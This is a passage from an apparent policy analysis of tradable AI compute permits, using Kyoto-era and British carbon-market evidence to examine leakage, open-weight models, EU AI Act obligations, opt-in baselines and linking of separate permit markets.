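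The sellers were mainly Russia, Ukraine and other countries of eastern Europe. Their economies had shrunk after 1990, the base year for the treaty's targets, so they had more allowances than they needed. Critics called the surplus hot air. Löschel and Zhang put it at 352 million tonnes a year. After the United States withdrew, the other buyers needed only 298 million, and the price fell to zero.

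Trading made the exit much worse for the climate. If the remaining countries had each met their targets without trading, they would still have cut 298 million tonnes. With free trade, they could buy surplus allowances at a price of zero and make no cuts. The same would happen with the three developers if C held 60 permits instead of 28, perhaps because it had received them before losing most of its customers. If A took part, the permit price would be 9.3. If A stayed out, B and C would hold 102 permits for 100 units of use, so B would not need to make the 18 units of cuts that a fixed limit would have required.

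Other models agree that the price would fall, but not on how far:

| Study | Price with the US | Price without the US, sellers compete | Price without the US, sellers hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Löschel and Zhang | $41 | $0 | $66 |
| Babiker and colleagues | Under $50 | Under $5 | About $25 |
| Böhringer and Vogt | $43 | Not modelled | $18 |

All prices are per tonne of carbon. *The evolution of a climate regime* (Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues, 2002) uses a model of the world economy and counts six greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide alone. Part of the price fall it reports comes from a rule change, because its price without the United States also reflects extra credits for forests and farmland that other countries obtained later. The other two studies apply the same credits before and after the US exit, so they isolate the effect of the exit better.

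Böhringer and Vogt, in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, assume that the former Soviet Union acts as a monopolist both with and without the United States, which is why their price stays well above zero. They ran the model 1,000 times, varying how easily people switch fuels and products. In 90% of the runs, the price was between $34 and $55 with the United States and between $14 and $20 without it. The drop therefore holds across those assumptions, though every run used the same model and assumed the same monopolist.

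The sellers' behaviour matters so much because the exit removed the real scarcity of allowances. In Löschel and Zhang's model, a cartel of sellers would offer only 126 million tonnes of allowances and earn $8.3 billion, whereas they would earn nothing under competition. The buyers would have to cut the other 172 million tonnes themselves. This is one of the few cases in which market power helps a scheme achieve its purpose. Böhringer and Löschel (2001), in *Market Power in International Emission Trading*, likewise find that market power keeps the treaty from amounting to business as usual.

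The sellers were the main losers from the American exit, as C is when A leaves. Babiker and colleagues estimate that annual allowance revenue in the former Soviet Union would fall from about $20 billion to $500 million. If Russia and Ukraine formed a cartel and held allowances back to raise the price, revenue would recover to $3 billion. Eastern European countries would earn nearly as much from the higher price without joining the cartel.

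Exit also changed the rules for those who stayed. The treaty could take effect only if it had ratifications from countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36%, so after it left, Russia or Japan could block the treaty alone. Canada, Japan and Russia used this leverage to win generous forest credits, and the European Union dropped its demand for limits on trading. Böhringer and Vogt's figures allow a rough separation of these effects:

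| Version of the treaty | Cut in global emissions in 2010 |
| --- | --- |
| Original targets, no trading, with the US | 9.6% |
| The same without the US | 2.8% |
| With forest and farmland credits added | 2.3% |
| With trading added | 0.7% |

The American exit accounts for most of the lost emissions cuts. Trading then removes more than two-thirds of the remaining cuts, because countries can use surplus allowances instead of cutting emissions. If the United States had taken part, the final version would have cut global emissions by 4.4%.

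Böhringer's *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn* (2002) also concludes that the treaty would require nothing beyond business as usual. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) reviewed this research and judged that the remaining countries would probably meet their joint target with virtually no effort, unless the sellers withheld allowances or saved them for later. These are forecasts of a market that had not yet opened, and they assume more orderly trading than diplomacy might produce. Babiker and colleagues, for example, thought governments might exchange allowances for loans or for support in joining NATO or the EU.

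The article *Bonn Voyage* estimated that without the United States, the treaty covered only about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, partly because developing countries had no binding limits.

The lack of binding limits on developing countries helped drive the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997 the Senate unanimously rejected in advance any treaty that did not also bind developing countries. Böhringer and Vogt add that the final version would have cost Americans $49 each a year, while a Swiss survey had found people willing to pay about $17 to protect the climate. That survey is weak evidence about American voters, but the Senate's position was explicit. An American government might raise the same objection to compute permits that did not bind Chinese developers.

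### Britain's separate carbon market

A state can also leave a common market and keep its cap. The United Kingdom left the EU's carbon market at the end of 2020 and opened its own in 2021. If C did this, it would keep its cap of 28 units, so total compute would stay at 140, but C could no longer sell permits to A. The price would be 12 in C's market and 24 in the other. The cuts would cost 648 instead of 600, an increase equal to more than half of the 84 that trading saves.

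British allowances at first cost about as much as European ones, and at times more. From 2023 they traded well below European allowances, although both sides kept their caps. The gap has several possible causes, including differences in the two caps and in demand for electricity, so it does not measure the effect of the split alone. But it shows that prices in two markets with similar rules and a shared history can diverge within a few years.

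In May 2025, the UK and the EU agreed to work towards linking their markets, so that each would accept the other's allowances. British prices rose on the news. This is consistent with the example, in which relinking would raise C's price from 12 to 20 and lower the price that A and B pay from 24 to 20. The EU's market is roughly ten times the size of Britain's, so British prices would change more than EU prices. Prices can start to converge before any link exists, because traders who expect one will save the cheaper allowance.

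A compute scheme split between, say, the United States and Europe would probably lose more liquidity than Europe's carbon market did when it was divided. Each half of the carbon market still has many power stations and factories, but half of a compute market with five large developers might have only two of them.

### Leakage

In the example so far, a developer that leaves uses exactly what it would have used if no scheme had existed. The scheme could also lead it to use more, which is leakage:

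leakage = increase in use outside caused by the scheme ÷ cut in use inside.

If C is out, A and B cut 48 units. With leakage of 25%, compute use outside the scheme rises by 12 units, from 40 to 52, and total use is 164 instead of 152. C's return from 20 units to 40 when it leaves is not leakage, because C would have used 40 without any scheme. At 100% leakage, the scheme would not reduce total compute, and above that it would increase it.

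Leakage also lowers coverage. A and B account for 74% of units before leakage (112 of 152) and 68% after it (112 of 164).

If permits make a signatory's service more expensive, some customers will switch to a developer that needs none, which is the simplest way for compute use to leak. Carbon markets have the same problem, but switching is easier with AI because a foreign developer can answer a query over the internet, while a foreign steelmaker has to ship its steel. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme is particularly exposed because its permits cover the compute that serves consumers. Permits for training runs would raise prices less directly, but customers might still move abroad if an outsider released a better model while signatories were waiting for permits.

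Companies can also relocate. Bornstein and Bedi object that a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres would encourage companies to move. For a chip that draws one kilowatt including cooling, the tax would be about 5 cents an hour. That is less than 3% of a $2 hourly rent, so few companies would move a data centre to avoid it. A permit that cost as much as the computing itself would give them a much stronger reason to move.

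Many carbon markets give companies free allowances to keep them from moving. This works only if a company loses the allowances when it leaves. If A could move abroad and still sell its 70 permits, the permits would give it no reason to stay. Rules that tie permits to current output avoid this problem but loosen the cap. Regulators can also give extra permits to firms they think might leave. Suppose the authority gives A 20% more, or 84 permits instead of 70. If this stops A from leaving, total use is 154 units instead of 170. If A would have stayed anyway, the authority has added 14 units unnecessarily. The authority cannot easily tell whether A would leave, and every large developer has a reason to threaten to do so.

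Another channel runs through the price of chips. When signatories need fewer chips, chips become cheaper, and outsiders buy more. Suppose that each $1 fall in the price leads outsiders to use d more units and manufacturers to make s fewer. Leakage through this channel is then

d ÷ (d + s).

If d is 1 and s is 3, a cut of 48 units lowers the price by $12, outsiders use 12 more units and manufacturers make 36 fewer. Outsiders therefore take up 25% of the cut, as in the example. In the short run, though, s is close to zero because the chips already exist. Outsiders could then take up nearly the whole cut if signatories sold or rented out their idle chips. Leakage would be lower if outsiders could not legally buy the chips, or if signatories used the chips for work that needed no permits.

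Oil and coal prices have a similar effect in climate models. Böhringer and Vogt report that leakage grows when a group of countries makes deeper cuts and when it restricts trade in allowances among its members. They also find that if countries could not trade allowances, the American exit would have raised Europe's loss of consumption under the treaty from 0.17% to 0.24%. Europe's target was the same, but Europe imports fuel, and world fuel prices would not have fallen as far. Similarly, if A stayed out of a compute scheme, its demand would keep chips expensive for B and C.

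Real carbon markets seem to have leaked less than critics feared. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers in the EU's market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut their emissions, and the researchers found no evidence that those emissions had shifted to unregulated firms or markets. But most of these manufacturers received free allowances, the allowance price was low for much of the period, and factories are hard to move. An AI developer can rent chips in another country within weeks, if suitable ones are available, so the French result is weak evidence that compute would stay put under a high permit price.

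### How much outsiders depend on the leaders

In AI, an opposing effect could spread a slowdown to developers outside the scheme, because followers have less to copy when leaders slow down. Followers can train a model on the answers of a more capable one (distillation), use algorithms that the leaders discovered, or steal the leaders' models.

The AI Futures Project relies on this argument in its August 2026 case for slowing American developers even if China does not follow. It estimates the United States leads by about four to eight months, and China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Both figures are judgements, and the group gives no calculation for the second.

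Together, these estimates imply that China's progress depends heavily on America's. At its present pace, China would close a gap of four to eight months in four to eight months. If closing it without American help would take a year, China would be moving at one-third to two-thirds of that pace.

A simple formula shows how much turns on this. Let L be the lead in months, i the share of China's progress that does not depend on the American frontier, and s the speed of American progress as a share of full speed. If the lead would otherwise stay constant, China catches up after

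L ÷ (i × (1 − s)) months.

For a lead of six months:

| Independent share of Chinese progress | Months to catch up if the US stops | Months if the US continues at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 15 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 |

The first row matches the AI Futures Project's estimate, but a row further down the table may be closer to the truth, for several reasons. DeepSeek got its results partly through its own methods, such as a way to compress the information a model keeps in memory while it works. Chinese developers could also keep copying existing American models after a halt, at least until they had matched them. Cheaper chips and relocating customers would help them, and their government might spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead.

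However, DeepSeek is not a clear counterexample, because its models also build on research that American companies published. The lead at full speed may also be less secure than it looks. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. A slower pace would give the companies time to improve security, which might lengthen their effective lead.

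Compute figures would not show this effect. With 25% leakage, C uses 52 units outside the scheme instead of 40. But if C has so little to copy that each unit achieves 25% less, those 52 units achieve only as much as 39 would have before. Leakage would then be positive in compute but slightly negative in capability.

The possibility that outsiders will catch up also affects the permit price. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, or relax its limits if China accelerated. Saved permits would be worthless if the government suspended the cap, so developers would have less reason to save them. Any report of a strong Chinese model could therefore move the price.

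An international agreement would avoid much of this. The AI Futures Project thinks it could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. But leaving late could be more dangerous than never joining. If signatories had kept accumulating chips without using them for capabilities, a breakdown would free all those chips at once and AI could advance very quickly. In the three-developer example, C's compute would double from 20 units to 40 on the day it left. The agreement would also have to deal with unmonitored chips outside its reach, which the group calls dark compute.

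### Who has signed up so far

No compute-permit scheme exists yet, so there are no refusals to study, but two voluntary AI agreements give some idea of who might stay out. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their AI Act duties on transparency, copyright and safety. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. Neither agreement limits compute or sets up a trading scheme.

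| Company | EU Code, as of August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Nvidia | Not a signatory | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signatories | Not signatories |

Declining to sign has different consequences under the EU's Code and the White House accord. The AI Act binds developers that offer their models in the EU whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta has refused one way of showing compliance but still has the duties. The White House accord is not backed by law, so a company that stays out has no obligation. A permit scheme could follow either pattern, but only the second would let a company avoid the scheme's obligations by declining to sign.

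Even if all the best-known American developers signed, most compute would remain uncovered. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and xAI together had about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Without Meta, the figure would be about a third. The scheme would cover a much larger share of the largest training runs, since these companies carry out many of them, but it would still not cover the Chinese developers most likely to catch up.

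Nobody can yet say whether the absence of Chinese developers would raise or lower the permit price. If they are short of chips, each extra unit of compute is probably worth a lot to them. They would then buy permits, and leaving them out would lower the price for everyone else, as when A leaves. If a scheme instead gave them more permits than they had the chips to use, they would be sellers, like Russia under Kyoto.

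## Open-weight models and who carries the obligation

Joining a scheme and publishing a model's weights are separate decisions. OpenAI signed both the EU's Code and the White House accord, yet it has published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. Alibaba signed neither, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max as available only as an online service. The two decisions are easy to confuse because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, that have signed neither agreement.

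### What publication puts out of reach

Suppose a model takes 10 units of compute to train, and its users need 30 units a year to run it. If the developer keeps the weights closed, it does all of this in its own data centres at home. If it publishes the weights, it still uses 10 units a year to run the model for some customers. Other companies and individuals use the remaining 20 units to run their own copies, and half of that compute is in countries that belong to the scheme.

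An authority could require a signatory with closed weights to hold permits for all 40 units. A signatory that publishes its weights still needs permits for training, because releasing a model doesn't change how many operations went into it. But if developers must hold the permits for inference, the authority can require permits for only the 10 units that the signatory runs itself. Bornstein and Bedi's inference permits would have this gap, except where a large company served copies to consumers and needed its own permits.

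A non-signatory with closed weights can train and run its model outside the member countries without permits. The authority could block the service or, if the developer rents computers in a member country, require permits from the computers' owner. A non-signatory that publishes its weights can also train without permits, but some people who download the model will run it in member countries, where the authority can regulate the data centres they use. In this respect, a non-signatory's open model is easier to regulate than its closed one.

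| Developer | Units covered if developers hold the permits | Units covered if data centres in member countries hold them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatory, closed weights | 40 | 40 |
| Signatory, open weights | 20 | 30 |
| Non-signatory, closed weights | 0 | 0 |
| Non-signatory, open weights | 0 | 10 |

Inference permits could also encourage developers to publish their models. Suppose C, in the three-developer example, publishes its model, and customers who would have used 10 of its 40 units run copies outside the scheme instead. C needs fewer permits and sells more of its 28. The price falls from 20 to 16.7, and A and B use the extra permits. The three developers still use 140 units, and the copies bring total use to 150. C goes from a net cost of 40 to a net gain of about 106, though it also loses the fees those customers paid. To keep the total at 140, the authority would have to cancel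 10 of C's permits or require permits from whoever runs the copies.

### Who should hold the permits

| Permit holder | What the authority reaches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The developer's own training and services | Copies that others run |
| Data-centre operator | All large-scale computing in member countries | Small machines and data centres abroad |
| Chip seller | New chips, whatever their use | Chips already in operation, smuggled chips |
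| Modifier | Further training of an existing model | Ordinary use of the model |

There are few developers, and they know early how much compute they will need. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's training compute before the main run starts. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission. But the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For a run that needs 100 permits at $1 million each, an error of that size is worth $30 million, so a permit scheme would need actual measurements.

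*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should act as intermediaries for AI regulation by keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. Cloud companies already measure compute for billing, and Heim and colleagues think they could also tell large-scale training from inference without using confidential information. A cloud company that held permits for this compute wouldn't need to know who had trained a model or whether its weights were public.

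Computers outside large data centres would still be a problem. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models of a year earlier, or even more recent ones. People could therefore run a model with last year's capabilities at home. Training a leading model at home is unrealistic, so this gap mainly affects inference.

A duty on chip sellers would also cover home computers if it applied to consumer chips. By the earlier estimate of 7 million chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP, one permit would cover about 200 H100s running continuously for four years. At $1 million a permit, the seller would pay $5,000 per chip, on top of the chip's price, which Bornstein and Bedi put at roughly $30,000. But like Plan A's permits for building hardware, this duty would not limit what the buyer did with the chip or how long it ran, and it would not cover the millions of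 AI chips already in use.

A mixed rule looks most practical, with developers holding permits for training, wherever they do it, and data-centre operators holding them for inference. The authority would have to ensure that nobody needed a second permit for the same operations. A signatory that trained abroad would still need permits, and so would a data centre in a member country that ran an outsider's open model. Nobody would need permits to run copies of open models abroad.

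### The EU's rules on open models

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, where anyone can copy it, the provider is the developer and not the repository's owner. The European Commission's guidelines explain how it will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

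Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the exemption as still in place after the July 2026 changes to the Act.

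To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence that allows only research use, or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence, does not qualify. The exemption also excludes models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

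Many open models fall below that threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, all released between July 2025 and January 2026, range from 4.2 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note lists a review of the compute threshold among the 2026 priorities.

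A foreign developer can avoid the duties by clearly barring others from using its model in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. A permit authority could apply the same rule by requiring the first company within its jurisdiction to hold permits for a foreign model's training. At $1 million a permit, a company that built on Kimi K2.5 would owe about $580,000 for computing done by the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Ten such companies would together hold permits for ten times the compute that Moonshot used. This double counting does little harm under a threshold, but under a cap it would use up permits for operations that nobody performed.

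### When modifying a model creates new duties

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their documentation has to cover only the modification.

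The one-third test would leave a large gap in a permit scheme. If a model took 100 permits to train, another company could use 33 permits' worth of compute to improve it without becoming a provider. Three companies could do so in turn and add almost as much compute as the original developer used. A permit authority would have to count such training from a much lower threshold, which is another reason to meter data centres.

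Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A company that removed a model's safeguards this way might use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative, but the company would pay almost nothing for a compute permit.

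Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and ask them to recall a model from the market. After a recall, a developer with closed weights can switch its model off. One with open weights can take down its download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

### Whether open developers would buy or sell

Judging by their recent models, open-weight developers would have little direct effect on a market in training permits. If a permit covered 10^25 FLOP, the five open models listed above would together need about 2.4 permits. By Epoch AI's more speculative estimates, GPT-5 would need almost 7 and Grok 4 would need 50. In Christoph's scheme, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt all five open models.

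Whether open developers bought or sold permits would depend mainly on how the authority distributed them. Open developers would be small buyers in an auction, but probably sellers if every developer received the same number free. They have less to gain from an extra permit than a company that can charge for every query, unless they make money in another way, such as by hosting their models or selling chips.

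They may also need few permits. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 120 times as much training compute. DeepSeek's model came out five months later, so it benefited from newer methods, and the estimate of Grok 4's training compute could be far off.

Open models might have a larger effect on other developers' demand for permits. If five companies each planned to train a ten-permit model but built on one published model instead, the total needed would fall from 50 permits to 10, plus whatever their modifications required. The permit price would fall, and other developers would use the spare permits if the cap still applied. The price of inference permits would also fall if customers moved from closed services to copies of open models run outside the scheme. In AISI's tests, open models were already cheaper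 to run. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task at listed prices, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, on cyber tasks that both solved every time. The difference would grow if Anthropic passed permit costs on to its customers.

### Credits or surcharges for release

AISI sees both benefits and risks in open-weight models. People can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them, because the developer can't change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including work by AISI's own Model Transparency team. This need for access is the best argument for giving developers safety credits when they publish weights. But a developer that keeps its weights closed can monitor users, improve its safeguards and cut off anyone who misuses the model. A developer that publishes them permanently loses these options.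 For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI therefore sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The EU's exemption waives the documentation rules because published weights and usage information already provide much of the transparency those rules are for. It leaves the duties on copyright and training data in place because weights reveal little about the training data. As a compromise, a safety-credit scheme could likewise count publication towards a duty to share information without reducing the developer's duty to prevent misuse.

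A credit just for publishing weights would be hard to justify. Developers that publish for commercial reasons would earn credits for something they would have done anyway. A second open model may also add little for researchers if a similar one is already available. A developer could provide much of the research benefit, without the irreversible risk, by giving the weights to a limited group of researchers under security rules.

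The argument for requiring more permits is stronger, but training compute is a poor basis for the surcharge. If a developer needed ten times as many permits for a model it planned to publish, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need 4.2 permits, still fewer than GPT-5 would need with closed weights. The surcharge could instead depend on how far a model's dangerous capabilities exceeded those of existing open models. A developer that waited until others had published equally capable models would need no extra permits, since its release would add little risk.

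Even a well-designed surcharge would let a rich company pay to release a model that should stay closed. Publishing a dangerous model has much the same effect as letting thieves copy it, except that anyone can get a copy. The earlier argument for security standards that companies can't trade therefore applies here too. An authority could charge for publishing models below some level of danger but would have to forbid publishing any above it. Neither rule would bind non-signatories, so the length of any delay would depend on how far their open models lagged behind signatories' models.

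### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open model and finding out how long ago the best closed models reached the same score. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from Epoch AI's estimate of three months in October 2025. AISI's July 2026 study covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, one of them also for hacking:

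| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capabilities | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

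AISI's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models from most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure is higher than most of AISI's. But it comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

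These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's four months could be nearly eight. (Some of the difference may come from the outside companies that run open models for private testers, if they run them badly.)

The lag also measures how long open models took to match a past level of closed models, and they may need longer to match today's. In an example from another index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched the score of 51 that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was the best open model yet at hacking but still far behind the leading American models,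 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Models that trail by half a year can still do harm. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How long a cap on signatories could last

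Suppose signatories would need 12 months at full speed to build a model with some dangerous capability, and open models trail by four months. Without a cap, signatories have the capability in month 12, and anyone can download a model with it in month 16. If a cap instead stops all progress by signatories today, outsiders still release such a model in month 16, provided they can keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

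The cap would then delay the capability's first appearance by four months, but not the date when anyone can download it. It would also remove the four months in which only closed models had the capability. AISI regards this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable open models.

If outsiders depend on the leaders, the cap buys more time. Let m be the months that signatories would need at full speed and L the lag, with i again the independent share of outsiders' progress. Outsiders then publish the capability after

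(m + L) ÷ i months.

With m at 12, a complete stop by signatories would cause these delays, in months:

| Independent share of outsiders' progress | First appearance, 4-month lag | First appearance, 7-month lag | Public download, 4-month lag | Public download, 7-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 26 | 16 | 19 |

How much non-signatories depend on the leaders again matters more than how far behind they are. A cap that only slowed signatories would gain less time than a complete stop.

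The calculation also assumes that outsiders can get all the compute the capability requires. This was plausible for the open models of 2025, which needed about half a permit each, but it may not hold for the next large advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking skill in April 2026, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. If matching such a jump takes far more compute than outsiders have, a cap on signatories could delay the capability for longer than the table indicates.

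## Ways to bring outsiders in

If non-signatories can catch up with capped developers or take their customers, an authority has good reason to want them in the scheme. It could let them join voluntarily, link its market with theirs, penalise them for staying out or reward them for coming in.

### Opting in

Suppose C has stayed out. A and B hold 112 permits, each permit costs 24, and C uses 40 units. The authority now offers C a baseline. If C accepts, it receives that many permits and must hold one for every unit it uses. C will join only if this leaves it better off:

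| Baseline offered to C | Does C join? | Permit price | Total use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | No | 24 | 152 |
| 31 | Yes | 19 | 143 |
| 40 | Yes | 16 | 152 |
| 60 | Yes | 9.3 | 172 |

If C joins with a baseline of 40, which is what it would use anyway, it cuts 16 units because cutting is cheap for it and sells the freed permits to A and B. Total use stays at 152, but the cuts cost 384 instead of 576. With a baseline of 31, C still gains slightly and total use falls. With a baseline of 60, C can sell 20 permits without cutting anything, and total use rises by 20.

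The authority doesn't know that C would use 40 units, and its mistakes will not average out. Suppose three outsiders are all like C, and the authority offers them baselines of 20, 40 and 60. The baselines are right on average, but the developer offered 20 stays out, while the other two join and receive 100 permits for 80 units of use. This is adverse selection. Outsiders know more than the authority about how much compute they would have used, and those offered generous baselines are the most likely to join.

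In its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, the Acid Rain Program bound only the 263 dirtiest large generating units but let owners volunteer others early. Montero (1998), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, found that owners volunteered 182 of about 620 eligible units, which increased the generating capacity in the programme by 47%.

Most of these volunteers had become cleaner before they joined. Their allowances depended on their emissions in the late 1980s, but railways had since cut the price of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. The volunteers' emissions fell from 1.38 million tons in 1985 to 0.97 million in 1993, while those of the eligible units that stayed out rose from 2.10 million to 2.51 million. In 1995, the volunteers received allowances for 476,000 tons more than they emitted. Montero estimates that about 226,000 tons of this gap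 (95% confidence interval 74,000 to 378,000) were real cuts and the other 250,000 were surplus allowances.

Montero also estimated that the owner of a typical coal-fired unit had a 32% chance of volunteering it. The chance rose to 84% if the unit's surplus allowances were one standard deviation higher. Low costs also raised it, to 70% for a unit with a dirtier fuel, which usually leaves more room for cheap cuts. Some owners joined instead to gain an exemption from stricter limits on nitrogen oxides later. They could secure it with a single year's membership and then withdraw.

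The voluntary rule seems to have done slightly more harm than good. Cheaper cuts saved $16.7 million, and the surplus allowances saved their users another $32.3 million. If each extra ton of sulphur dioxide did $300 of harm, the surplus would eventually cause $51 million of damage in present value. The net loss is about $2 million, with a range from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million. EPA's much higher estimate of the harm per ton would raise the loss to several hundred million dollars. Montero blames much of the loss on the unexpected fall in rail prices and argues for designing opt-in rules better rather than abolishing them.

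If an AI authority based newcomers' permits on their past compute use, fast-growing developers would stay out. A developer whose use triples each year would receive permits for last year's use, which is only a third of what it would use now. The volunteers would mainly be developers whose growth had stalled, perhaps because they had cancelled a large training run. Basing permits on forecasts would attract more developers, but would give them a strong incentive to exaggerate their plans.

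### Larger units

Economists have proposed larger units as a partial cure. Van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger is Better*, model landowners who can earn credits by not clearing forest. Each knows whether clearing would pay, but the regulator can only estimate it. Some owners who would have cleared their land get a strict baseline and stay out, so the forest is lost. Others would have kept their trees anyway but get a lenient baseline, and the regulator pays them for nothing. If the price of a credit is p, each real reduction costs

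p × (1 + spurious credits ÷ real reductions).

With three spurious credits for every two real ones, a price of 10 therefore means paying 25 for each real reduction.

The solution is to give a whole region or country one baseline and make it join or stay out as a whole. Suppose the authority estimates baselines for 25 developers at 40 units each, and each estimate is typically off by 10. If the errors are independent, its estimate of the 1,000-unit total is typically off by only 50, or 5% instead of 25%. Van Benthem and Kerr (2013), in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, find that larger participating units improve efficiency and reduce payments to sellers, although no version of their scheme is ideal.

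Their 2011 paper also finds drawbacks in two simpler remedies. Paying less for each credit raises the share of spurious credits, and a uniform discount on safety credits would do the same. Stricter baselines generally improve the quality of credits but also keep out some owners who would have made real reductions.

Larger units would probably help less with AI. A country may have only a few leading developers, and errors in forecasting their compute would not be independent. The fall in rail prices led EPA to misjudge many power stations at once, and an unexpected chip shortage could likewise make compute forecasts wrong for several developers at once. The country would also have to make its developers comply.

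Opt-in rules bring more developers under the cap and make the permit market more liquid, since newcomers can trade. However, the surplus permits that newcomers bring could weaken the cap. A low baseline reduces this risk but attracts fewer developers.

### Linking separate markets

A state might refuse to join a foreign scheme but be willing to run its own. Linking the two schemes then lets developers in each use permits from the other. This removes lasting price differences, such as the one that opened between British and EU carbon prices, and spreads a shock in one scheme across both.

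Suppose two markets are each identical to the original three-developer market. In one year, strong demand raises the price in the first to 30 and weak demand lowers it in the second to 10, and the cuts cost 1,500 in total. Linking the markets brings both prices to 20 and lowers the cost of the cuts to 1,200. But if demand is strong in both and each price is 30, linking saves nothing. *Carbon Dating*, a 2017 article by Baran Doda and Luca Taschini, shows that a link is worth more when the partner's market is large and volatile and its shocks come at different times from those in the home market. It also shows that linking is worthwhile only if these gains cover the cost of setting up the link.

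In AI, many shocks would hit every market at once. A chip shortage raises costs everywhere, and a published algorithm spreads within weeks. Failed training runs and lost customers are more specific to one company, so linking markets would still help with those. It would also add traders, which matters a lot if each market has only two or three large developers.

The main danger is that governments may change their caps once they can sell permits. In a 2003 article, *International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*, Carsten Helm found that when trade is possible, governments less worried about pollution tend to issue more permits and those more worried tend to issue fewer. Total emissions can rise or fall.

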